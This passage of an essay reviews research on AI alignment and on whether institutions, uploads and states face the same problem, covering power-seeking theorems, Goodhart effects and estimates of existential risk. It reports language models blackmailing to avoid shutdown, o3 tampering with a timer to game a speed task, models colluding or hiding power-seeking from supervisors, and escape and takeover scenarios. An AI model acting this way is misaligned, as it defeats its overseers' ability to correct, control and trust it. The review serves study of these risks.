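The economists' version treats the employer's own aims as given, but several recent papers question them. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the present economy pursues growth at the expense of human wellbeing and the environment, and that "we can hardly expect" AI from such an economy to do better. They believe that aligning AI requires aligning the economic system first. In their view, the pressure on developers to compete, make a profit and move fast conflicts with safety. They recommend treating AI as a commons, preferring tools to autonomous agents, capping resource use and aiming for enough instead of the maximum. These ideas come from post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries.

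O'Neill and colleagues write that people who develop general AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would be training it to pursue exponential growth. This is the weakest step in their argument. Developers actually train models on text, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, not on GDP. Commercial pressure more plausibly affects which systems companies build and how long they test them, which could still do serious harm. But growth-oriented economies have also produced very safe airliners, because regulators, insurers and frightened passengers made crashes expensive. This counts against the idea that the economy has to change first, since better rules for a single industry can help a great deal while the rest of the economy stays as it is.

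Society also gets into AI through the training data. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) starts from experiments in which many leading language models resorted to blackmail when they faced a conflict of goals or a threat to their continued operation. Sornette and colleagues think this behaviour is familiar from human society, though many people took it as a sign of something alien. They use a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who sorts human relationships into four basic forms: sharing within a group, ranking by authority, taking equal turns and trading at a price. Blackmail combines ranking and trading, because the blackmailer imposes terms but also names a price. Unequal treaties, debt traps and take-it-or-leave-it contracts from a monopolist combine the same two forms, and the written record is full of them.

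A model that learns from the record of human dealings learns all the patterns in it, including coercion. Most human dealings are friendly, so most of the model's are too, and training on human ratings makes the friendly patterns more prominent. According to Sornette and colleagues, this training doesn't erase the others, which can return when the stakes are high and there are few alternatives. They regard the failure as structural because human institutions were already coercive before models learned from them. They fear that general AI would amplify familiar human strategies and remove the delays that have allowed badly designed institutions to survive.

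This account is plausible, but Sornette and colleagues argue for it from theory, and existing experiments don't distinguish it from other explanations. Instrumental convergence also predicts blackmail, because blackmail is a good way to avoid a shutdown, whatever one's goal. Testing the two explanations against each other would require training a model on writing without any coercion in it and seeing whether the model invented blackmail by itself. If Sornette and colleagues are right, there is some support for a common theory of people, states and models, because the same patterns of bargaining would explain all three. But the mechanism that connects them is how language models learn, and studying it takes the specialists whom proponents of the narrow view want to protect.

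In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) offer the most developed plan for aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time, whereas O'Neill and colleagues would fix the economy first. Edelman and colleagues argue that an AI which perfectly follows its organisation's intentions can still do harm if the organisation's goals conflict with everyone else's. They describe how a social media user's wish for real connection is lost as it passes up through the system. The recommendation software records it as engagement, the company counts it as daily active users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue.

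They blame this partly on how institutions and AI systems represent what people want. A ranking of preferences can record that someone chose a career over a relationship, but not whether she did so out of ambition or under pressure from her family. Written principles convey more, but they don't define what counts as a value, and an AI moderator that follows them may ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would also record the reasons behind a choice and how one value depends on another, such as caring about honesty because it makes trust possible. A recommendation system and a regulator could then work from the same description of what people value.

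Edelman and colleagues propose one way of describing values for both AI and institutions, which would give the two a common method. They concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. They call for a coordinated research programme that spans both fields, which comes close to asking for a common budget. For now, their case for it rests on the hope that the same way of describing values will suit both.

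### When the AI obeys

If the narrow field succeeds completely, developers will know how to build AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers or users want. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider what could follow if such an AI were better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work and powerful enough to dominate humanity. A misaligned AI with these abilities may take over, but an aligned one would let whoever controls it take over, and they doubt that anyone should be trusted with that much power. The danger of deliberate misuse even depends on alignment, since a dictator can't carry out his plans with a system that ignores him.

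Some philosophers reject the first half of this dilemma. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power is often no more useful for reaching a goal than moderate power, and that disempowering humanity has its own downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that these downsides would be small for a sufficiently superior system. They add that more resources always help with an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure. They admit that their case is credible but not established, and that settling it would take extensive evidence.

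Some simple arithmetic shows why success at alignment can't be the end of the matter. Let p be the chance that developers manage to align such a system, t the chance of a catastrophic takeover if they fail, and m the chance of catastrophic misuse if they succeed. Then

total risk = (1 − p) × t + p × m

Suppose, only for illustration, that t is 50% and m is 20%. Raising p from 50% to 90% then lowers the total risk from 35% to 23%. Misuse accounts for 18 of those 23 percentage points, and even perfect alignment would leave a risk of 20%. If m were higher than t, better alignment would increase the total risk.

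The formula treats m as fixed, but people can change it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the tradeoff depends on circumstances and that some kinds of alignment could in principle avoid making misuse easier, though they judge that many current techniques plausibly do make it easier. They recommend making systems more robust, using control methods as well as alignment, and above all governing AI well.

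So alignment research can't leave out the operators' goals. This is the strongest argument for funding work on AI and on its operators from one budget, because a funder who pays only for work on making AI obedient may be shifting the danger from the machine to its owner without reducing it much. It is a far weaker argument for using the same methods, because the operators are people and organisations, and the means of restraining them include courts, elections and inspections. A foundation could fund research on these institutions and on neural networks without asking the same researchers to do both, which would address most of the worry that a broad field would lose its specialists.

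### Misaligned or merely harmful

If "misaligned" can describe AI models, oil companies, parliaments and the world economy, it may come to mean no more than "harmful". Edelman and colleagues similarly warn that "sociotechnical alignment", meaning research that takes social institutions into account, could become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance on what to choose.

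The best reply is to keep the whole original definition. For Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, an AI is misaligned when it chooses its behaviour by a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant people. To call any other agent misaligned, one has to name what it pursues, whose welfare counts and how the two differ. An earthquake pursues nothing, so it is not misaligned, however many people it kills. A surgeon who makes a fatal mistake while trying to save a patient is not misaligned either, because her goal was the right one. A surgeon who operates needlessly because the hospital pays by the operation is misaligned even if every patient recovers. The distinction is useful because the first surgeon needs more training, while the second needs a different contract.

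Calling an agent misaligned is less informative the larger the agent is. Kuipers could point to a company that overruled its own founder, but an economy doesn't make decisions in that way. Governments do pursue growth, which may not serve their citizens, but then the misaligned agents are the governments. Citizens also disagree with each other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on people's own assessments of their interests. Someone has to decide collectively which values to pursue, and any decision will go against some people's values. For example, someone who lives on a hill may not want to pay a tax for flood defences. When O'Neill and colleagues call the whole economy misaligned, they mean roughly that it does more harm than a better one would, and saying that instead would weaken their proposals very little.

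## Which parts of the alignment problem depend on the agent being artificial

The arguments for a narrow field and for a broad one each rest on several premises, and a premise that holds for a trained model may fail for a state. The three agents that wanted the river valley (the model, the uploaded schoolteacher and the corporation) cover most of the possible kinds of agent, and an enhanced human and a state cover the rest. The enhanced human has a living brain that genetic selection or an implant has made far more capable than anyone's today.

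The table shows whether the main premises hold for each of the five. Nobody has yet produced an upload or a person enhanced to that degree, so those two columns are predictions.

| Premise | Used by | Trained model | Upload | Enhanced human | Corporation | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its goals came from a search that scored only its behaviour | Narrow view | Largely | No, unless someone retrains it | No | No | No |
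| It could run much faster than people, in many copies | Narrow view | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| It could manage without people | Narrow view | Perhaps later | Perhaps later | No | Only if AI replaces its staff | Only if AI replaces soldiers, officials and taxpayers |
| Researchers can retrain it, read its internal states and rerun its decisions | Narrow view | Yes, imperfectly | In principle | No | No | No |
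| More power would help with most goals it might have | Broad view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It can score well on a measure and miss the point | Broad view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Near-absolute power could come within its reach | Broad view | Perhaps later | Perhaps later | Unlikely | Unlikely while states resist | Sometimes, within its borders |

Only one of the narrow view's premises, the one about where goals come from, applies only to the trained model. The other three apply about as well to the upload, because they depend on running as software. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) lists advantages that a future AI could have over a brain, such as reasoning up to a million times faster and reading thousands of books in seconds. The uploaded schoolteacher would share many of them. At ten thousand times her old speed, she would finish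 a ten-hour novel in under four seconds. Rewriting her own code might be harder, since a scanned brain is no easier to understand than a living one.

### Avoiding shutdown

Imagine an agent with two buttons in front of it. One switches it off for good. The other keeps it running and lets it bring about any one of three outcomes, say a garden, a library or a car park. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, we might give each of the four results a value at random, independently and from the same distribution. Each result is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Shutdown comes top a quarter of the time, so three-quarters of the possible goals favour avoiding it. If the second button offers n outcomes, the share is

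n / (n + 1)

which comes to 99% for 99 outcomes.

Counting gives the same answer, since the highest value goes to something other than shutdown in 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different values to the four results. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) count the same way for Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him, and if he turns right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Four of the six ways to assign three different values to these outcomes favour turning right.

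Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had proved a general result of this kind for agents that always choose perfectly. They defined an agent's power in a situation s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ) / γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s already, which it can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and E takes the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose freely between two states, and stay in the one it prefers, has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments where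 someone can shut an agent down, keeping more options open is best for most reward functions.

Real agents don't choose perfectly, but Turner and Tadepalli showed that the tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't depend on perfect choice. It's enough that the agent is "retargetable", meaning that changing the settings of the process that produces it can redirect it from one outcome to another. If there are n times as many ways to redirect it towards survival as towards shutdown, at least n times as many settings lead to survival. A program that always presses "down", whatever its settings, isn't retargetable. An early learning algorithm that never left the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge wasn't retargetable in practice either, because no reward for treasure elsewhere could have sent it there. Better algorithms explore further and are easier to redirect, so Turner and Tadepalli expect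 the tendency to grow with ability. They write that their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on what the agent is made of. If the schoolteacher faced the same two buttons and her values were drawn by lottery, she too would avoid shutdown three times out of four, but her values didn't come from a lottery. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains the problem with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a man who would rather rob her, and under the counting argument that man is equally likely. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of options, most ways of assigning the values favour a crime, but Thorstad is no more dangerous than before.

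Thorstad makes the same objection about AI. Developers choose training data and rewards for a purpose, and he expects a highly capable system to learn enough from them to avoid the worst values, even if the training is far from perfect. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is only weak evidence about what a model would do, because in the simulated blackmail experiments that Sornette and colleagues discuss, models chose harmful actions even when they acknowledged the ethical constraints.

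The random-goals premise is therefore false for an upload and doubtful for a trained model. Researchers would have to study training to find out how doubtful it is, which is what proponents of the narrow view want them to do. The premise doesn't fit firms and states either, because although their goals are often bad, we usually know a good deal about them in advance.

Thorstad has another objection, which applies to every agent. Suppose designers replace the off switch with a large set of harmless internal states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If there are enough of these states, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering them. Perhaps designers could then make any AI harmless this way. More plausibly, a sensible agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, in which case the number of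 outcomes an option leads to is a poor guide to whether the agent will choose it.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim by showing that an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose an option that strictly adds to what it can do. But real options are rarely this easy to compare. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. Option B lets it raise any one outcome's chance to a half and leaves the others a sixth each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally will choose A, because it can rule out that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose B, because a half is better than a third. In cases like this, we can't tell which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

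Both agents would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts much more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about agents with many strong rivals. When an agent has strong rivals, seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things it wants, such as a quiet private life. The difference depends on the agent's position, so it applies to a dictator as much as to an AI model, although software would reach that position more easily because it is fast and can be copied.

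### High scores and true value

Every agent in the table can also game a proxy. Suppose someone wants items with a high true value V but can see only a score S, which is V plus an error X. V and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected true value of an item with a given score is then

E[V | S] = S × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)) = S / 2

An item scoring 4 has an expected true value of 2, so on average half of its score is luck. Picking the highest scorers still works, because an item scoring 8 is better on average than one scoring 4.

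This changes if the error has a heavy tail, which means that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. The Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with a very heavy tail. If the error follows a standard Cauchy distribution and the true value stays normal, the expected true values are roughly these:

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Cauchy error |
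|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a score of 100 gives almost no information about true value, because it almost certainly comes from a huge error. Items scoring 2 have a higher true value on average than items scoring 100.

The error can do even more damage if it isn't independent of the value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case where the least valuable items tend to have the largest errors. For example, sellers with the worst goods have the most reason to fake their reviews. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that high scores can indicate low value when errors follow a power law. With normally distributed errors, the measure loses its connection to the goal only very slowly as one pushes it higher.

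*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) applies the idea to language models trained on human ratings. A common safeguard penalises a model for straying too far from its original behaviour. If the errors in the ratings have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, a model can get very high ratings without straying far and still be no more useful than before, but training can work well when the errors are milder.

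These calculations depend on how large the errors can get and how hard someone searches for high scores, not on what the agent is made of. A teacher who changes students' answers can raise their marks only to the top of the scale, but a program that can rewrite its own score has no such limit. A training process may also try millions of ways to raise the score.

Some teachers change their students' test answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt examined years of test results from Chicago's public schools. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained suspicious runs of identical answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and found that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often cheating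 occurred.

AI models also cheat. METR, an organisation that tests them, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. It found that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) on one set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (less than 1%) on a larger and more varied set. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program run faster and tampered with the timer. OpenAI has since replaced o3, so these rates are weak evidence about newer models. They also can't be compared with Jacob and Levitt's figure, which counts classrooms in a year rather than attempts at a task. In both studies, though, cheating varied a great deal with the circumstances.

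The remedies for cheating by teachers and by models overlap. A school district can send in outside invigilators so that teachers never handle the answer sheets, and a laboratory can put the scoring code where the model can't reach it. A district can also dismiss a teacher, which may frighten the others, whereas a laboratory can retrain the model. But teachers can learn from punishment, and models from retraining, to hide what they do. Ngo and colleagues warn that seeking power often helps a model earn rewards, so supervisors who penalise the power-seeking they see could be rewarding the model for doing it discreetly. A dishonest teacher might similarly learn to change fewer answers. The laboratory can at least test the retrained model far more often than a district can test a teacher.

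### Whether people would be safer

If the upload's goals come from a person, how safe she is to others depends partly on what people do when nobody can stop them. Economists study a mild version of this in the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger who has no say. In *Dictator Games* (2011), Christoph Engel pooled results from more than a hundred papers. On average, people gave away about 28% of the money, and roughly a third gave nothing.

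Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues studied something closer to political power in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). They made some participants leaders, who decided how much they and their followers were paid. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing an option that reduced the total for the group. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to do so if they had more followers or a wider range of options. In the second, with 240 participants, people who had scored higher on honesty started out less corrupt, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

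These experiments involve small sums and last a few hours at most. The leader can't punish a critic or change the rules, and he goes home to people who have power over him. The results might be too pessimistic, since people may take a game less seriously than a real country, or too optimistic, since the experiments don't reproduce the effect of being flattered for twenty years. History offers longer cases, but rulers are a biased sample. Many of them reached the top by betraying others and stayed there by fighting off rivals, which would make almost anyone suspicious. Very few people have received enormous power without seeking it and then felt safe in keeping it, as the schoolteacher would.

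The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that most people share something with a stranger when they don't have to, which is more than anyone can assume about an agent with random goals. But a sizeable minority keep everything, and greater power makes some people worse. These failings matter less in a society where many powerful people can restrain each other than in a project that uploads a single volunteer and lets her become more powerful than everyone else.

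Some people hope that enhanced humans would be safer than AI and could help solve the alignment problem. An enhanced person would have a childhood and friends, and she would have a body, so the police could arrest her. She would think at roughly human speed, so other people would have time to notice what she was doing. If genetic selection produced her, she would also take about twenty years to grow up.

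The case for uploads is weaker, even if each of them starts out kind. A society of uploads running at ten thousand times normal speed would live through ten thousand years in one calendar year, roughly the time since the early farmers. Its values could change as much as ours have since then, without anyone doing anything wrong or anyone outside having time to object. An upload's values are also easier to tamper with than a living person's. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change her priorities. Surgeons can't do this precisely to a living brain, but someone who owned the computer running an upload might eventually be able to do it. The upload's goals would then come partly from a training process, making it more like the model in the table.

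An enhanced human looks safer than a trained model of similar ability, mainly because she is slower and nobody can copy or edit her. An upload is safer than the model only while she remains roughly the person who was scanned.

### When institutions no longer need people

The table's row about managing without people is the most likely to change. Supporters of the narrow view are reassured that firms and states depend on people, who can strike, refuse orders or stop paying taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could gradually remove this protection, even without a single breakthrough or a hostile AI.

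The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part in them. If AI becomes cheaper or better at a job, firms that don't use it lose business to those that do. Governments under pressure from rivals may also replace officials and soldiers with AI. Once a government's revenue comes mostly from automated industry, it has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Losing influence in one area then makes it harder for people to resist losing it in another. For instance, people without wages have less money for political campaigns, and a government that doesn't need them can more easily ignore their protests. If people can never regain their influence, the result is an existential catastrophe, even though nobody planned it.

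*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the part of this process that involves jobs, in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to meet their basic needs. The danger is unintentional and comes from many systems at once, so there is no single misbehaving machine to switch off. Much of the protection would have to come later in the process, from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people still have what they need.

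Several objections are serious. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that two gradual scenarios, the one just described and another by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This is a large assumption, because people who are losing their jobs are also customers and voters, and they would have strong reasons to interfere long before they became powerless. Falling sales, new laws or sabotage could all slow the process.

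Rights also don't follow usefulness as closely as the argument suggests. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and hasn't abandoned its citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and governments elsewhere have used oil money to rule without their people's consent. Pensioners also live among workers who expect to retire one day, and so have a reason to protect pensioners' interests. No country has yet had to sustain democracy when hardly anyone's labour mattered.

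Wider ownership might also help. If everyone held a share in the automated firms, or if governments taxed those firms and passed the money on, people could live well without wages. But a share has value only while courts enforce it, and machines might by then have replaced the officials and police who carry out their orders too.

The early steps of the argument are believable because they require only ordinary competition. It is much harder to show that the loss would be permanent, because every way of reversing it would have to fail, including elections, strikes and revolts. Even so, the argument makes it harder to separate AI from institutions, since an obedient model in every office could still make a government less dependent on the people it governs. Researchers would find nothing wrong by examining the models alone, and if they studied only the government, they might not notice the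 change until the next strike failed.

### Which methods transfer

Audits work on all five agents. Accountants examine companies, inspectors visit prisons, and evaluators test models. In every case the auditor needs independence from the agent and access that the agent doesn't control. Jacob and Levitt could catch cheating teachers because they had years of answer sheets and no stake in the results. Enhanced people and very capable models would be harder to audit if they understood the inspection better than the inspectors did.

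Separation of powers also transfers, but copying can weaken it. A constitution divides authority among people with different careers and ambitions, so a judge gains little by covering for a president. A developer can similarly have one model propose an action, a second check it and a third control access to the equipment. If all three are copies of the same model, though, they may make the same mistake or work together. Turner's dissertation describes a scenario in which very capable agents collude and their developers don't notice, because large neural networks are so hard to interpret. Using different models and leaving some of the authority with people would reduce this danger. Copies of the schoolteacher would raise the same problem, since they would be unlikely to rule against one another as judges.

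Incentive design for people and companies applies only partly to AI training. A company responds to a fine for polluting a river because it already wants money. A reward during training changes the model itself, and as Turner and Tadepalli note, this doesn't ensure that the model will want the reward or pursue it in new situations. Strongly rewarding an imperfect measure is dangerous with both people and AI. But while a bonus requires predicting how someone will respond to it, a training reward also requires finding out what sort of agent it has produced.

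Argument is another method, and it already works on people. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, suggests that developers can influence a mindless AI only through its algorithms and behaviour, but could also influence a conscious one by engaging with its understanding of the world. This distinction is less clear for today's language models. Whether or not they are conscious, they often change their answers when someone gives them a good reason, and they may also do so when the reason is bad.

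Researchers can retrain an artificial agent, read its internal states and rerun its decisions. They cannot do this with a company or a government, whose staff remember what happened and can keep their thoughts private, or with an enhanced person. A brain scan might reveal something, but far less than a laboratory can record from an artificial neural network.

All three methods could in principle work on an upload. Technicians could save the schoolteacher's state, offer her a bribe, record what happened in her simulated brain, and restart her with larger and larger bribes until she accepted one. They could then edit her until she refused it. If she has the experiences and interests of the woman they scanned, this would be a grave abuse, and her consent to the original scan would hardly cover it. A field that included uploads could therefore borrow most of the machine researchers' tools, but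 it would first need the rules that protect human subjects.

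## The case that AI is the greatest human-caused existential risk

People who rank AI above nuclear war, pandemics and climate change usually fear that developers will build an AI system that plans better than people do, and that its goals will turn out to be wrong. They know that war and disease have killed vastly more people than AI has, but they think AI is worse because the system would work against anyone who tried to correct it.

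### An opponent that can plan

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contrasts the passive damage from a nuclear meltdown or plane crash with the danger from a capable AI system with the wrong goals, which would try to defeat the people containing it. Contamination from a meltdown is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. The AI system could copy itself elsewhere before people cut its power, or avoid showing a warning sign they were watching for. Climate change is also passive, since a warming ocean doesn't try to get around the sea walls that engineers build.

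Carlsmith considers pathogens a closer analogy, because they copy themselves and evolve. But a virus evades vaccines through random mutation and selection, and it can't plan ways to stop people from making them.

Wars also involve opponents who plan and adapt. Governments, for example, have responded to missile defences with decoys and more missiles. But generals on opposite sides are about equally clever, and nearly all of them want their own country to survive. The AI in this argument could outthink everyone and might have no reason to keep anyone alive.

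Recovery would also be harder after an AI takeover than after a nuclear war. Once a nuclear war ended, the warheads would be gone and the soot would eventually settle, so any survivors could plant crops without an enemy trying to stop them. An AI system that had taken control would still be there, and it would have a reason to keep survivors weak, since they might switch it off or build a rival. This affects the ranking because an existential catastrophe has to be permanent. With made-up numbers, if a nuclear war had a 20% chance of happening and a 1% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects if it did, it would carry an existential risk of 0.2%. A loss of control with only a 2% chance of happening, but a 20% chance of being permanent if it did, would carry a risk of 0.4%.

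The argument applies only to systems that seek power. If a diagnostic program gave a million patients the wrong treatment, that would be a disaster, but hospitals could stop using it and it wouldn't resist. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how such a failure could reach an existential scale before people corrected it.

The argument also relies on the assumption that superior intelligence brings superior power. The usual evidence is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are stronger. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they train.

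The case also depends on how well people can shape AI systems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that an AI could become very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, without matching all of them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), he added that it is becoming harder to tell how capable these systems are. Samuel Marks leads scalable oversight at Anthropic, which means finding ways to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not Yet Have A Plan'*, he says that current methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He describes a tentative industry plan to build an AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's models, but people would first have to be sure that this AI was itself aligned.

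Nobody has tested a method for controlling a system that is generally more capable than its overseers, because no such system exists yet. Researchers can rehearse by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. These rehearsals differ from the real case because they still involve people who understand the task better than either model.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith turned this worry into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The claims concern AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy, that make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and that understand what they could gain by having power over people.

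| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
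| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's two lowest figures, 40% each, are for the third and fifth claims. On the third, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults before release, and he thought successful deception by a system was a fairly specific behaviour that might be uncommon. But he also thought companies might knowingly take the risk, especially if their rivals did.

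The fifth claim requires a much larger jump than the figures suggest. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and Americans did not lose control of their country. Yet he thought the situation would look dire by the time AI had caused a trillion dollars of damage, since the world would already have ignored many smaller warnings.

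Carlsmith first published his 5% estimate in April 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. Modest changes in the figures behind the estimate can shift it this much. If the third, fourth and fifth figures each rise by ten percentage points, the total goes from 5% to 9%, and if each falls by ten, it drops to about 2.5%. When he tried high and low values for all the claims, he got totals from about 1% to 40%. He also reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

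Yudkowsky has criticised this way of estimating as the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call anything almost certain, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate, whatever the true probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't reach a total above about 53% with six steps, or 28% with twelve. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If power-seeking AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, we would have learned something alarming about how well governments and companies respond, and that should change our estimate for the next step. The conclusion could also be true even if one of the claims were false. For example, a laboratory without a strong incentive to build a dangerous system might still build one out of scientific curiosity.

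Carlsmith accepted the last point, so he treated his figure as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two to it. In reply to the rest, he noted that it is easy to overlook how many things have to go wrong when an argument has few steps. He also reworked his own argument into three claims, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this is a weak check, because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six claims.

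Other biases could have made his estimate too high. He suspected that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways their authors never considered. He also discussed AI mostly with friends and colleagues, who were heavily selected for being worried about it.

Carlsmith also didn't estimate the other risks, so his calculation doesn't show how AI compares with them. A 5 percent chance by 2070 would make AI the greatest risk only if nuclear war, pandemics and climate change were each less likely than that to permanently ruin humanity's future. Many people who worry about AI think each of them is less likely, including Ord, who ranked AI first in *The Precipice*.

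### Extinction as the most likely outcome

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much stronger claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superhuman AI. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on alignment for many years. He told CNN in September 2026, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he meant "literally everyone on the planet dying" and considered it the most likely outcome.

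Soares thinks AI could cause human extinction without hating anyone. He argues that almost any goal would give an AI reason to acquire computers, an example of instrumental convergence. If escaped systems don't care about people and have no other reason to keep the planet habitable, he expects them to transform it into something we couldn't survive.

This differs from Carlsmith's claim in what happens to people. Carlsmith's argument ends with humanity permanently out of power, which could mean extinction or survival under the control of machines. The weak point in Soares's account of extinction is the assumption that the systems wouldn't care about us at all. A system that controlled the Earth could keep a few million people alive with a small share of its resources, so even a slight concern for them might be enough. Survival under those conditions would still be an existential catastrophe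 by Carlsmith's definition, so someone who doubts Soares on this point can accept Carlsmith's entire argument.

They also disagree about the odds, though by less than "5%" and "most likely" suggest. The book predicts extinction only if someone builds superhuman AI, so a reader could agree with all of it and still think extinction unlikely because they expect governments to prevent that. Carlsmith's 5% includes the chance that nobody can build powerful systems by 2070. Assuming they can, his 2021 figures imply a risk of about 8%. That is still far below "most likely", even allowing that Carlsmith's systems could be much less capable than a superintelligence.

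Most of the remaining gap between Carlsmith and Soares comes from disagreement over whether people will get a second chance. In Carlsmith's argument, companies can find the fault in testing, decline to release the system, or react to early accidents. He gives humanity better than even odds of keeping control even after a trillion dollars of damage. Soares expects a system that improves itself without human help to find strategies beyond anything people can imagine, so people may have no time to respond between the first serious trouble and catastrophe. Carlsmith deliberately relied less on such rapid self-improvement.

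Soares therefore considers the details of how it would happen unimportant. You can predict that a chess champion will beat you without knowing which moves she will play. But that prediction is based on thousands of games that champions have won, under rules that both sides must follow, and no one has observed a superintelligence taking over the world. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that such appeals to an unfathomable intelligence are "handwaving".

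### What laboratory researchers said in September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after spending three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In a thread quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* (2026), he wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

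His colleague Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In a later post, he said he considered the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Coxon drew the same distinction on CNN. In International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* (2026), he says there is no risk of extinction "right now" because current models aren't clever enough to outsmart us to that degree.

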